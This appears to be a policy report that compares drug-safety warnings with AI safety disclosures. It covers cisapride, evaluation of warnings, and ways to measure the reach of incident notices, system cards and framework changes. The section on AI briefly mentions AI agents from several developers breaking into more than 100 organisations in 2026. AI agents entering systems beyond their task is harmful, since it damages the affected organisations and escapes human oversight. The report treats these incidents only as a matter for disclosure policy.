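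This work needs a body that pools reports from many companies. In the example, a company could calculate the 4 percent from its own files, but the 1 percent requires reports on other companies' products. When several companies sell the same ingredient, each may see only one or two cases. Some harms also come from combining two companies' drugs. A public body can also check how companies describe their cases. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented incidents in which companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported.

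Cisapride, a heartburn drug sold in the United States from September 1993, shows how much these reports can add. Early experience with more than 23,000 patients suggested it was remarkably safe, according to *Systematic review*, an overview of the heart risks of this type of drug. A study of almost 37,000 patients in the UK and Canada found no clear link with serious heart rhythm disorders, but its margin of error ran from a fifth of the normal risk to almost ten times that risk, so it could not rule out a serious danger.

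By April 1996, the FDA had received reports of 34 patients on cisapride with torsade de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm, and 23 with a prolonged QT interval, an electrical disturbance of the heart. Four of these patients had died, and 16 had been resuscitated after their hearts stopped. Wysowski and Bacsanyi (1996) reported the cases in the New England Journal of Medicine, in *Cisapride and fatal arrhythmia*.

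### How many reactions go unreported?

Doctors and hospitals report only a small share of the harmful drug reactions they see. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises a 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir, which gathered 43 estimates from 37 studies in 12 countries. The median estimate was that 94 percent of reactions went unreported. For particular drugs with a known serious reaction, the median was still 85 percent.

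Even life-threatening reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study that found 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a condition in which large areas of skin die, over six years. The national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4 percent of them. Reporting was much higher at one Australian centre, where staff had reported 71.6 percent of 81 severe skin reactions.

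Underreporting harms signal detection less than these figures suggest. If doctors reported 6 percent of reactions to every drug, the ratio in the example above would still be 4. Detection suffers when reporting is uneven, or when a reaction is so rare that underreporting leaves almost no cases to find. A raw count of reports is also a poor measure of how dangerous a drug is.

### The cisapride warnings

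The manufacturer sent American doctors letters about cisapride in 1995 and 1996, with little effect on prescribing. In June 1998 the FDA declared the drug contraindicated (not to be prescribed) for patients with certain heart-related risks or other diseases, and for those taking medicines that interacted with it. The agency also expanded the boxed warning, and the manufacturer sent another letter.

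*Contraindicated use of cisapride* (Smalley et al., 2000) examined what doctors did after the warning. It compared 24,840 patients who received cisapride in the year before the warning with 22,459 who received it in the year after. The patients' medical records came from two managed care organisations and one state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes.

| Site | Users who should not have had cisapride, year before | Year after |
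|---|---|---|
| Managed care organisation A | 26% | 24% |
| Managed care organisation B | 30% | 28% |
| State Medicaid programme | 60% | 58% |

Contraindicated use fell by about two patients in every 100. The drop was also small among people who started the drug after the warning, even though their doctors had no established treatment to interrupt. Smalley concluded that the FDA's action had "no material effect" on contraindicated use.

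Another study of insurance claims covered 131,485 cisapride prescriptions written after label warnings began to appear. Of these, 3.4 percent overlapped with a prescription for a drug that should not be combined with cisapride, according to the label. (Smalley's figures are much higher partly because they count patients rather than prescriptions and include dangerous illnesses as well as drugs.) In half of the overlapping cases, the same doctor had prescribed both drugs, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer publication. Those doctors could have known about the other medicine, so poor communication between doctors explains only part of the problem.

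Piening and colleagues judged the 1998 warning more favorably in their review. They found that the early American letters had no impact but that those from 1998 onwards achieved their aim, although they count Smalley's study among those that found no effect. The findings differ partly because researchers measured different things. Total use of a drug can fall while the share of users at risk stays the same, and at Smalley's three sites the number of cisapride users did fall by about 10 percent.

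By the end of 1999, the FDA had received reports of 80 deaths associated with heart rhythm problems in people taking cisapride. Public Citizen's *Letter Requesting Ban on Cisapride (Propulsid)* says these reports were the basis for the March 2000 announcement that American sales would end, and informs the FDA of 23 more deaths. *Drug-drug interactions and QT prolongation as a commonly assessed cardiac effect* explains that American patients could then get the drug only through an investigational programme with entry criteria. The decision was no longer left to each doctor, as it had been under the warnings.

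### Do warnings usually change prescribing?

Piening and colleagues found 50 studies, published between 1996 and early 2010, of drug-safety warnings. Whether a study found that a warning had its intended effect depended heavily on the study's method. Of 25 analyses that compared prescribing only before and after a warning, 72 percent found the intended effect. Of 27 that tracked prescribing at many points in time (interrupted time series), 41 percent did, and another 41 percent found mixed results.

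The second approach is better because it accounts for trends already under way. Suppose prescriptions for a drug were already falling by 100 each month. Monthly prescriptions would average 1,200 fewer in the year after a warning than in the year before, even if no doctor had read it. A before-and-after study would attribute the whole drop to the warning. Smalley's study has this weakness too, but it found almost no improvement, so the usual worry about exaggerated success does not apply.

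The 50 studies are weak evidence about how well an ordinary warning works. None could rule out other influences such as media coverage, and none randomly assigned doctors to receive a warning. About two-thirds concerned just three kinds of drug: a type of contraceptive pill, a class of antidepressants, and cisapride.

*Impact of safety-related regulatory action on drug use in ambulatory care* (Piening, Reber and colleagues, 2012) found similar results for a broader set of warnings, using Dutch data on drug use outside hospitals following 58 direct letters. Use was lower in the short term after 48 percent of the letters and changed in the long term after about a third. Where use fell in the long term, it fell by about 27 percent on average.

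Doctors respond more readily to the general message that a drug is risky than to detailed instructions. A review of American warnings, cited in *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents*, found that advisories often reduced use of the drug but increased patient monitoring only briefly. Regulators in Australia and the UK warned that the diabetes drug pioglitazone might cause bladder cancer, and specified which patients were at greater risk. *Pioglitazone use in Australia and the United Kingdom following drug safety advisories* found that use fell substantially in both countries over the next 11 months, but no more among the patients at greater risk than among others.

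### Letters, bulletins and websites

The best evidence on whether sending works better than publishing comes from the UK. *Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK on prescribing* (2020), by Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues, reanalysed published data with a single time-series method to estimate how far prescribing of each drug, 12 months after a warning, differed from the level projected from earlier trends. The table groups these warnings by message and, separately, by how doctors received them.

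| Warning | Average change in prescribing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drug withdrawn | −78% | −60% to −96% |
| Use restricted or changed | −34% | −12% to −55% |
| "Be aware" of a risk, with no specific advice | −11% | −8% to −15% |
| Direct letter | −47% | −27% to −68% |
| Drug bulletin | −13% | −6% to −20% |

A drug bulletin is a regular publication that mixes safety warnings with other news about medicines. Letters may look more effective partly because regulators save them for the most serious news, including withdrawals. To reduce that problem, the researchers also compared letters and bulletins using only warnings that restricted or changed a drug's use. Prescribing still fell more after letters (42 percent) than after bulletins (17 percent), though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Most of the underlying studies had a high risk of bias, because doctors may have been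 reacting to research or news published around the same time.

Dutch doctors and pharmacists rarely learned of drug risks from the regulator's website. For *Healthcare professionals' self-reported experiences and preferences related to direct healthcare professional communications* (2012), Piening, Haaijer-Ruskamp and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 3,488 of them and received 1,141 replies. It asked about four recent safety issues, each covered by a letter to healthcare professionals. Depending on the issue, 56 to 88 percent of respondents knew about it. Asked how they had found out, 59 percent named professional journals, 49 percent the letters and 5 percent the website. Nearly two-thirds said they never visited the site to look up safety issues.

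Sixteen percent of respondents, and 28 percent of general practitioners, were not familiar with the drug-safety letters. Respondents estimated that they took some action, such as changing a treatment or telling colleagues, after 29 percent of the letters they received. People who care about drug safety were probably more likely to return the questionnaire, so the true figures may be worse.

The problem may partly be who sends the warnings. Respondents rated safety information from the Dutch regulator 4.1 out of 5 for trustworthiness and information from the drug industry 2.7, but the industry sends the letters. A randomised trial, *The Additional Value of an E-Mail to Inform Healthcare Professionals* (2013), tested whether an email from the regulator would help. All 215 eye doctors and hospital pharmacists in the trial were due to receive a manufacturer's letter warning that pegaptanib, a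 drug injected into the eye, could seriously raise the pressure inside it. The regulator also emailed 110 of them.

Two weeks later, 81 percent of questionnaire respondents who had been sent the email knew about the risk, compared with 47 percent of those sent only the letter. Nine people in the email group said they had acted on the warning, and nobody in the letter-only group did. The differences are large, but only 40 people answered. If nobody who ignored the questionnaire acted on the warning, the email prompted about 8 percent of its recipients to act. The trial also doesn't show whether the difference came from the use of email, a trusted sender or a second notice.

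A warning can reach a doctor without making clear who should act on it. *How direct healthcare professional communications are operationalised by general practitioners*, a 2024 survey in Ireland, recommends deciding which tasks belong to general practices and which to hospitals. It also suggests putting alerts in patients' electronic records so that doctors see them while prescribing. Only 6 to 8 percent of the general practitioners and pharmacists surveyed responded, so the survey's suggestions are more useful than its statistics.

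### Warnings that did harm

In the 1990s British regulators advised women to stop taking certain newer contraceptive pills because these pills doubled the risk of blood clots, though the risk was still lower than during pregnancy. Many women changed pills or gave up the pill altogether, and conceptions and abortions rose. The regulators later dropped the restrictions and reworded the warning. Piening and colleagues cite this case in their review as an example of a common problem. When researchers looked for unintended effects of warnings, they nearly always found some. For instance, after warnings about antidepressants for children and teenagers, prescriptions for adults fell too.

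A warning may do similar harm when it discourages people from taking a drug that prevents disease. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration* found that use of varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, fell by 38 percent in Medicaid after FDA warnings. Some people who would otherwise have taken it may have kept smoking.

Across the seven health outcomes that Weatherburn and colleagues could analyse, the harms that the warnings aimed to prevent fell by an average of 10 percent, while unintended harms rose by 7 percent. The two percentages can't be subtracted from each other, because the harms differ in kind, frequency and severity. But the rise in unintended harms means that a fall in prescribing is not enough to show that a warning did good.

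### How Europe evaluates its warnings

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI* (2024) sets out how companies and regulators should check whether safety measures, including warnings, have worked. It distinguishes four results: getting the message to people, changing what they know, changing what they do, and improving health. The right-hand column below applies this approach to the 1998 cisapride warning.

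| Result | What evaluators can measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Share of the intended recipients who got the material; web page views, set against the size of the audience | Share of prescribers who received the letter |
| Knowledge | Awareness, understanding and recall | Share who could name the drugs not to combine with cisapride |
| Behaviour | Prescribing, dispensing and use of recommended tests | Share of cisapride users who should not have been taking it |
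| Health | Frequency and severity of the side effect | Dangerous heart rhythms among users |

Smalley measured only behaviour, so nobody can tell from the study whether doctors missed the letter, misunderstood it or decided to carry on. Each would need a different remedy. A second letter might help doctors who never saw the first, but would probably do little for those who read it and disagreed.

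When a drug needs more than the standard label and leaflet, the company must write a plan for distributing the extra safety material and have national regulators approve it. The plan lists the recipients, the timing and any supporting channels, such as journals or professional societies. The guideline suggests a first evaluation after 12 to 24 months and a full one within four years. It also tells evaluators to look for unintended effects, such as patients switching to a less suitable drug, and to consider whether news coverage or a change in clinical guidelines could explain the results.

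Researchers have so far studied prescribing much more than whether warnings reach doctors. Of 153 studies that Goedecke (2018) reviewed, 55 percent measured changes in drug use, 27 percent health outcomes, and 18 percent knowledge, behaviour or clinical practice. *Improving patient safety through medicine risk communication* says there is still no standard, regular system for monitoring how well risk communications work.

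### What carries over to AI

The most useful feature of drug safety to copy is a body that receives reports from every company and reads them together. AI incident reports go to different offices, depending on which law applies. If one office had received prompt reports of the break-ins by OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026, it might have recognised a shared problem while each company still thought it was dealing with its own mistake.

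Such an office would have little use for the statistics at first. A ratio like the one for the invented heart drug needs thousands of reports, and the few frontier developers have so far had a modest number of known serious incidents. The office would have to compare detailed cases, more as the early thalidomide investigators did, and would need fuller descriptions than the short plain statement that California requires.

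AI regulators could also adopt the practice of approving a distribution plan and checking the results. Europe's timetable would be too slow, because the first evaluation comes at 12 months and a developer may have replaced the model by then.

AI developers would find it harder to build a mailing list like the ones drug companies use. Doctors and pharmacists need a licence and usually belong to a professional body, so a drug company can write to every eye specialist in a country. The Dutch researchers got most of their survey addresses from professional associations. An AI developer has contact details for its account holders, but may not know who at a customer's company decides how to use the model. It has no list of the people affected by that use, or of everyone who has downloaded a model with public weights.

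Pharmacies and insurers record each prescription, and a drug's label states which patients should not get it, so outsiders could use existing records to judge whether doctors followed the cisapride warning. Outsiders have no comparable record of how customers use an AI model, and would depend on developers to share data from their logs.

System cards also tend to describe a model's risks without telling a particular customer what to do, so they are more like the "be aware" warnings in Weatherburn and colleagues' comparison than the restrictions. Prescribing fell by 11 percent after "be aware" warnings and by 34 percent after restrictions. Some of that gap must come from regulators using restrictions for more serious risks, but a notice telling customers to remove an agent's access to their payment system would at least give them a specific action to take, and an evaluator could check whether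 they took it.

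## How could the reach of an AI safety disclosure be measured?

The sender of a safety disclosure could measure its reach by listing the intended recipients beforehand, then counting how many had received, opened, understood and acted on it by a given date. This would be fairly easy for a notice to regulators. It would be harder for a document posted for anyone to read, because the publisher would first have to decide who the intended readers are. Someone would have to run an experiment to find out whether sending a disclosure reaches more people than posting it.

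No AI developer or regulator is known to measure reach this way. The formulas, audience measures and experiment proposed below borrow from methods researchers use for drug warnings and software vulnerabilities.

### A formula for reach

Let N be the number of named addressees and Nₖ(t) the number who have passed stage k by time t. Reach at that stage is the share of all addressees who have passed it:

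Rₖ(t) = Nₖ(t) / N

Each stage also has a conditional share, which counts only the people who passed the stage before. With four stages, multiplying the conditional shares gives overall reach:

R(t) = N₁/N × N₂/N₁ × N₃/N₂ × N₄/N₃ = N₄/N

Multiplying the conditional shares cancels out the intermediate counts, so overall reach is the share of addressees who got to the last stage. The conditional shares are still worth calculating because they show where the other addressees dropped out.

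Suppose a developer emails 40 officials about a flaw in one of its models and checks the results two weeks later.

| Stage | Addressees | Share of all 40 | Share of previous stage | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 38 | 95% | 95% | 2 |
| Opened | 24 | 60% | 63.2% | 14 |
| Answered questions about it correctly | 15 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 9 |
| Acted | 9 | 22.5% | 60% | 6 |

Overall reach is 0.95 × 0.632 × 0.625 × 0.6, or 22.5 percent. Nearly all the addresses work, so correcting the two bad ones would barely help. More officials dropped out at opening than at any other stage, but the lowest conditional share is at the last stage, where 60 percent of those who understood the notice acted on it. If 80 percent of them had acted, three more officials would have done so. If 80 percent of those who received the notice had opened it, about two more would have acted, assuming optimistically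 that the additional readers were as attentive as the 24 who did open it.

The formula works only if everyone counted at one stage has passed the earlier ones, so the sender should separately count people who skip a stage. "Acted" should also include a recorded decision to do nothing.

The example assumes that all 40 officials can act on their own authority. If they can't, the measurement needs a separate stage for whether they pass the notice on. Only 29 percent of pharmacists said they shared drug-safety letters at a practice meeting in the Irish survey, *How direct healthcare professional communications are operationalised by general practitioners*.

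Surveys about valproate, an epilepsy drug that can harm an unborn child, show why the two kinds of share need to appear together. In *Awareness of Risk Minimization Measures for Valproate and Pregnancy Prevention Program Compliance*, a survey of Romanian pharmacists, 64.1 percent of those who had received the safety information said they had read the letter in full. But 60.7 percent of all the pharmacists didn't recall receiving anything, so at most about a quarter had both received the letter and read all of it.

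Correct answers also need to be compared with a baseline, because people may already know the facts. *Effectiveness of risk minimisation measures for valproate*, a survey of European physicians, found that 78.9 to 97.6 percent of those who recalled both a letter and educational material answered the key questions correctly. Of those who said they had received neither, 60.4 to 93.2 percent still answered correctly. In the invented example, some of the 15 officials might have given the right answers before the email arrived.

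### How long acknowledgement takes

A sender should also report how long it took for half of the addressees to acknowledge the notice, which shows the typical delay, and how long it took for 90 percent, which shows the delay among slow responders. The sender should calculate both figures from all addressees, including those who never reply.

Suppose 20 of the 40 officials acknowledge the email within one day, 28 within three days and 30 within ten days, and the other ten never do. The median time to acknowledgment is one day, but the 90th percentile can't be calculated because it requires 36 replies. A company that left out the ten silent officials could truthfully say that more than 90 percent of those who replied did so within three days.

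Only a reply from a person should count as evidence of reach, because automatic replies show only that the mail system works. Incident notices need to be timed from the event and from its discovery, as well as from sending. Timing OpenAI's Medicare notice only from sending, for example, would miss the 84 days before the email.

### Measures for each audience

| Audience | What to measure | Who could collect it |
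|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Acknowledgement by a named official; time until someone with power to act has the notice; follow-up questions | The regulator, with the developer's sending records as a check |
| Researchers | Awareness and understanding; attempts to repeat the tests; corrections after outside criticism | A university, or the organisers of a transparency ranking |
| General public | Share of a random sample who recall the main fact | A polling firm or public statistics agency |
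| Affected organisations and people | Share whom the developer has contacted successfully; time to contact; repairs | The developer, with an outside auditor or a cyber agency checking |

Reach is easiest to measure among regulators, since there are few of them and they keep records. California's Office of Emergency Services could record when each incident report arrived and when a responsible official read it, then publish the median delay in its annual summary without identifying any company.

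Follow-up questions are more ambiguous, because a careful reader may ask more questions than someone who skims. Sorting them by type would help. A question about the number of incidents, like the one the European Commission put to OpenAI and Anthropic, points to a gap in the notices, while a question about how an agent chose its targets might show only that the official had read the notice closely.

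Researchers could start from the survey in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026), which covered 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In that survey, 29 percent of people who use generative AI knew of or had used system cards, compared with 73 percent of people who build AI products and 68 percent of policymakers and policy experts. Users who knew of system cards also rated them less useful than builders did, at 69 out of 100 compared with 80. The question combined knowing of system cards with using them, so we can't tell from the answers how many people had read one.

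The policymakers' figure is also shaky. Smith and colleagues questioned only 56 policymakers and recruited most of them through their own contacts and those contacts' contacts. These recruits probably know more about AI documents than the average official. Even a random sample of 56 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

Survey questions about a disclosure must not give away the answer. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI Addendum II* (2024) advises against asking doctors whether they know that a certain drug is unsuitable for a certain disease. An AI survey should likewise ask "Which safety tests does OpenAI's framework require for fine-tuned models?" rather than "Did you know that OpenAI no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models?"

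A low response rate can make even a well-worded survey useless. In Ireland, only 6 percent of the general practitioners invited to a survey took part. If every respondent to a survey like that knew about a warning, the share of all invitees who knew could still be anywhere from 6 to 100 percent. Researchers surveying 200 AI evaluators could avoid this problem by paying them and phoning those who don't reply, but doing the same for a whole profession would cost far too much.

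Replications and corrections are better evidence of close reading than survey answers, but they are rare and can take months. A lack of replications may also mean that nobody could repeat the test, a common problem among the claims Chaudhury examined.

Members of the public may say they have heard of an incident when they haven't, because it sounds familiar. Pollsters could include a fictitious incident in a survey to see how often this happens. If 12 percent say they recall the real incident and 5 percent say they recall the fictitious one, probably about 7 percent truly recall the real one.

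When an agent has broken into an organisation, contact should count as successful only if a named person there confirms receiving the notice and knows which systems the agent entered. OpenAI could already calculate how many of the more than 100 organisations it has notified meet this standard. But a developer controls the list of affected organisations and could improve its figures by leaving some out, so an auditor would need to compare the list with the agents' logs.

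### System cards

A developer can identify groups that ought to read a system card, even if it can't name everyone who might. These groups include outside evaluators, other developers' safety teams, the officials who supervise the company and security staff at large customers. The developer could survey a sample from each group about a few facts that should affect their decisions. For Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, one such fact might be the UK institute's finding about Mythos 5 and safety research tasks. Checks after 30 and 90 days would usually be soon enough. Acting on the disclosure could mean that an evaluator repeats a test or that a customer limits what the model can do.

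Reach could also be measured by how long it takes someone to point out an omission. In May 2026 OpenAI published a governance framework under which it would give every new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the Midas Project's claim that the system cards for OpenAI's major releases since then contained no such tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. The first of those releases came in June and Fortune published the accusation on 14 September, so the issue took at least 76 days to reach the press. The Midas Project may have noticed it sooner.

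### Framework changes

When a developer changes its safety framework, it matters how much a reader could learn about the change from the developer's own explanation. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures this by comparing successive versions of safety frameworks, listing each material change to a commitment, and checking whether the developer's changelog or announcement identifies it. The "silent revision rate" is the share of material changes that the developer's explanation doesn't identify.

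Eight revisions that came with an account of what had changed contained 392 material changes. Under the strict version of the measure, 64 percent were silent, meaning that the account either omitted the change or mentioned its general subject without saying what changed or in which direction. For example, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI-accelerated research and said in its announcement only that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Under the lenient version, which does not count such partial mentions as silent, the share was 30 percent. Changes that weakened a commitment were silent more often than changes that strengthened one (70 percent compared with 52 percent, under the strict version).

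The rate limits how much addressees can understand. If 60 percent of them opened a typical account and understood all of it, but read nothing else, those readers would learn of about 36 percent of the changes on average. Reach, averaged over all addressees and changes, would be about 21 percent. Sending a redline, a copy with every edit marked, would raise the limit. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced in full, the redline marked all five material changes, though it didn't show which edits mattered.

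These figures depend on judgements about which changes are material and which count as announced. Language models helped with the first round of coding and did all the independent checks. Their codes differed from Zhu's fairly often on whether an account announced a change fully or only partly. Agreement was much better on whether it mentioned the change at all, so the lenient rate is the more dependable of the two. The EU's AI Office receives every signatory's framework updates and could calculate the rate itself.

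A second measure for framework changes would be how long it takes someone outside the company to notice a change after it is posted. For Anthropic's exception to its security standard in May 2025, it took nine days. The Midas Project could record these times on its Watchtower dashboard.

Automated monitors would make the dates more precise, but only to within the time between saved copies. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial monitor, saved OpenAI's governance framework page just after midnight on 4 September and again about 24 hours later, so it could date an edit to within a day. That edit removed a "Loading…" message and changed a link but left the policy the same. A measure of reach should therefore use the time when a person first says publicly that a change is material.

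An average of known detection times would be too short, because it would omit changes that nobody has found. To account for those, a researcher could take a random sample of the 392 changes on Zhu's list, search for the first public mention of each, and report the share with no mention. The list also includes edits made without a new version number. Meta, for instance, deleted "match or" from its framework's description of the models it covered but kept the label "version 1.1".

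The time from detection to correction is also worth recording. After Anthropic's White House commitments went missing, Jack Clark said the company hadn't meant to remove them and was working on a fix, People of Color in Tech reported.

### Incident notices

An incident notice may have only one addressee, in which case reach is either 0 or 100 percent and response times are more useful to measure. The sender should record how many hours pass before a person acknowledges the notice, before someone with authority receives it, and before the organisation fixes the vulnerability.

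The last of these is hard to see from outside, but the software experiments offer a way to measure it. In *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021), each message contained a personal link to a tool that let recipients check whether their system was still vulnerable. A developer could offer a similar tool for a flaw its agent had used. Victims could check whether their repairs had worked, and the developer could see the results with their consent. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020) notes that recipients often want such a tool, although providing one has had little effect on how many fix the problem.

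### Testing whether sending makes a difference

People who receive direct notices may already be more attentive than those who don't, so comparing the two groups would not prove that the notices worked. Randomly assigning who gets a notice would solve this, as it did in the software experiments.

Suppose a developer with a list of 600 business customers posts a revised framework. It emails the changes to a random 300 and leaves the others to find the page. After two weeks, researchers ask both groups what the framework now requires and, with customers' permission, check whether they have changed how they use the model. The developer then emails the remaining 300. The difference between the groups at two weeks would show how much emailing customers added to posting the framework.

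*Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* used a similar design. It compared emails and letters, each with or without a description of how an attack might work, and included a fifth group of 304 recipients who were initially sent nothing. The researchers distributed recipients with each type of vulnerability across the groups, monitored them for a month, and then emailed everyone who was still vulnerable.

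The number of participants needed depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. If 20 percent of customers would learn of the change from the posted page and 30 percent from the email, the experiment would need about 290 answers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At a 50 percent response rate, that means surveying about 1,160 customers in total.

People also forward notices. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) describes how companies in the comparison group, if told early, could have contacted business partners in the other group, making it impossible to tell what had caused a repair. The researchers therefore waited until the end of the study to notify the comparison group, and judged the harm from the delay to be minimal. In an AI experiment, colleagues should all be in the same group. The experiment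 would then need more answers, because colleagues tend to answer alike. With five people per company and a modest correlation of 0.2 between colleagues, each group would need about 520 answers, 1.8 times as many as before.

There are too few regulators for this design. Even with 40 officials, split into two groups of 20, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 10 percent to nearly 50 percent. Current AI laws name only a handful of offices, and a developer can't withhold a legally required report from a control group. Researchers could instead randomise the notices, for example by following half of them with a phone call, but would need years of incidents to collect enough. Regular drills with clearly labelled test messages would produce data sooner, but staff might respond faster to a drill than to a real notice (the observer effect). *Best Practices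 for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) warns that recipients who realise they are in an experiment may change their behaviour and invalidate the results.

A survey can cause a similar problem. Someone in the posting-only group who is asked about a framework may then read it, so researchers should question each person only once.

An experiment on incident notices could compare an email alone with an email plus a phone call, since no one should leave a hacked organisation uninformed for the sake of a control group. For system cards and framework changes, the experiment could notify the control group two weeks later. This delay would do little harm, since most of the group would not otherwise have received anything.

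### Ways the figures could mislead

Page views and downloads are the easiest figures to collect, but they are easy to misread because software may account for most of the requests, as with the SEC's EDGAR database. Filtering this traffic is becoming harder because an AI agent that fetches a system card may be collecting training data or answering an official's question. A developer should publish its filtering rules with the count and report automated visits separately.

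People who get a summary from a chatbot may never open the document, so page views would not count them. The summary may also leave out important information. A researcher could easily test this by asking several widely used models to summarise a system card and checking how often the summaries include the few facts chosen for the survey.

Opening a document or seeing a notice is weak evidence of understanding it. In the Romanian survey, 86.9 percent of pharmacists had noticed a QR code on valproate packages, but only 48.7 percent knew what it was for. Clicks can also overstate how many people opened a document, because some security software opens the links in an email before anyone has seen it.

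Tracking also intrudes on recipients' privacy. With personal links, a company could see which official had read its incident report, and when, while the official's agency was deciding whether to investigate. Regulators should keep those records themselves and release only totals. A researcher who criticises a developer has similar reasons to want an outside body to run any survey and keep the respondents' names.

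Figures become less reliable once a company's reputation depends on them. A target for opening rates encourages companies to write alarming subject lines and doesn't help readers who open the message but don't understand it. A company can also raise its figures by shrinking the list of addressees. In the invented example, a developer that removed the 16 officials who never opened the email could report an overall reach of 37.5 percent, though only nine people had acted. To prevent this, an outsider should approve the list before the notice goes out. The EMA applies a similar safeguard to drug warnings by expecting companies to define success in advance.

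## When does more notification do harm, and what should be sent to whom?

More notification does harm when it overwhelms the office that receives it, spreads errors or dangerous details, or makes companies afraid to look for problems. Careful design can avoid much of this harm. Incident notices should go to regulators and affected organisations. System cards and safety frameworks should stay public, with an alert to regulators and researchers when they change.

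### Could reports swamp regulators?

Banks have reported suspicious transactions to governments for decades, so they provide the best evidence on overload. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts 2006, final version 2011) models how a bank decides what to report. The bank checks each transaction and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. It can choose whether to report the transaction, but it can't tell the government how suspicious the transaction is. The government fines the bank for laundering it fails to report, but the only burden of reporting an innocent customer is the paperwork.

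Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 transactions are money laundering, and that the bank's checks correctly classify 90 percent of the criminal transactions and 90 percent of the legal ones. The checks flag 18 of the 20 criminal transactions and 98 of the 980 legal ones. If the bank reports only these 116, about one report in six concerns real laundering. If it reports all 1,000, one in 50 does, and investigators know no more about which transactions are criminal than they would without any reports.

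High fines push the bank towards reporting everything. In this example, an unflagged transaction has a 0.226 percent chance of being laundering. If investigators uncover a tenth of unreported laundering and a report costs $50 to file, reporting an unflagged transaction costs the bank less than the expected fine once the fine exceeds about $221,000 (50 ÷ (0.00226 × 0.1)). Takáts therefore recommends lower fines, a fee for each report, or a period free of fines for banks that report well.

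US figures up to 2004 fit the model. Fines rose steeply and banks filed more and more reports, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But much else changed after the September 2001 attacks, and money-laundering prosecutions are only one use of the reports.

Later studies have mixed results. *Are Higher Suspicious Transaction Report Volumes Associated with More Future Money-Laundering Convictions?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) found that EU countries with more reports tended to have more convictions later, but the link was not statistically significant after accounting for lasting differences between countries and trends common to all of them. In Italy, one report in 16 helped with criminal proceedings already under way and one in 99 led to a new investigation, according to *From (Possible) Detection to Action* (Nazzari and Aziani, 2025), which also found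 signs that accuracy fell as volume grew. However, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that banks filed more reports when Italian authorities inspected them, and that the extra reports were not just poor ones. Inspections may be a safer way to get more reports than very large fines.

A report that nobody reads on arrival can still be useful later. American institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects them. Filings from banks and other businesses prompted only 11.7 percent of the criminal investigations the IRS opened that year, but in 88.6 percent of those investigations, the main subject appeared in at least one filing. This overlap doesn't prove the filings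 helped, since they include millions of routine cash reports.

Those cash reports show how a fixed reporting threshold can become outdated. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, a threshold set in 1972. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4 percent of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would have eliminated at least 90 percent of each year's reports. AI laws that define a frontier model by a fixed amount of computing could have the same problem, because cheaper computing will bring more developers above the threshold.

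AI regulators receive nowhere near such volumes. If they received a separate report for each of the 100 or so organisations that OpenAI has notified, one official could read them all in about a year, at two working days each. The burden would be much greater if everyone who builds or uses AI agents had to report. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), which calls for independent reporting to cover more than frontier developers, notes that hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools were in circulation by early 2026. If 200,000 tools each produced one report a year, reading them at the same pace would take about 1,800 officials.

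An AI developer can also give much more information than the bank in Takáts's model. It can grade an incident's severity and explain what it has confirmed, which would help officials decide what to read first. The state AI laws fine developers for missing reports but not for needless ones, which is the kind of one-sided penalty Takáts warned about. Because the laws' reporting triggers are so narrow, though, too few reports is the more likely problem for now.

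An office that lacks the right staff can be unable to handle even a few reports. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, say that a government recipient needs secure systems, technical expertise, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a similar concern about a proposed federal system for testing models before release. Developers could go ahead if the government's evaluators missed their deadline, so the requirement's effect would depend on whether the evaluators had enough staff. When legislatures widen a reporting duty, they should also fund staff to read the reports.

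### What if people overlook the notice?

In the 2021 study *Now I'm a bit angry*, Mayer, Zou and colleagues asked people about real data breaches that had exposed their email addresses. The 302 affected participants each saw up to three of their breaches, and had not known about 74 percent of those shown. When they had known, they had most often heard from the hacked company or a breach-monitoring service, each in 31 percent of cases, compared with 12 percent for the news media.

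The study doesn't establish that people ignore notices, because the researchers couldn't tell whether the companies had sent any. Zou, quoted by the University of Michigan School of Information, thought companies either failed to notify people or wrote notices so badly that people disregarded them. Some participants may also have received a notice and forgotten it. When the researchers later asked participants to pick out a breach they had just seen, 42 percent chose "none of these".

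People who know about a breach may still do nothing. In *Awareness, Intention, (In)Action*, Mayer, Zou and colleagues questioned 108 of the participants again about six months later and found a sizable gap between what people had planned to do and what they did. Some forgot, some didn't care, and others thought acting was too much trouble or felt resigned.

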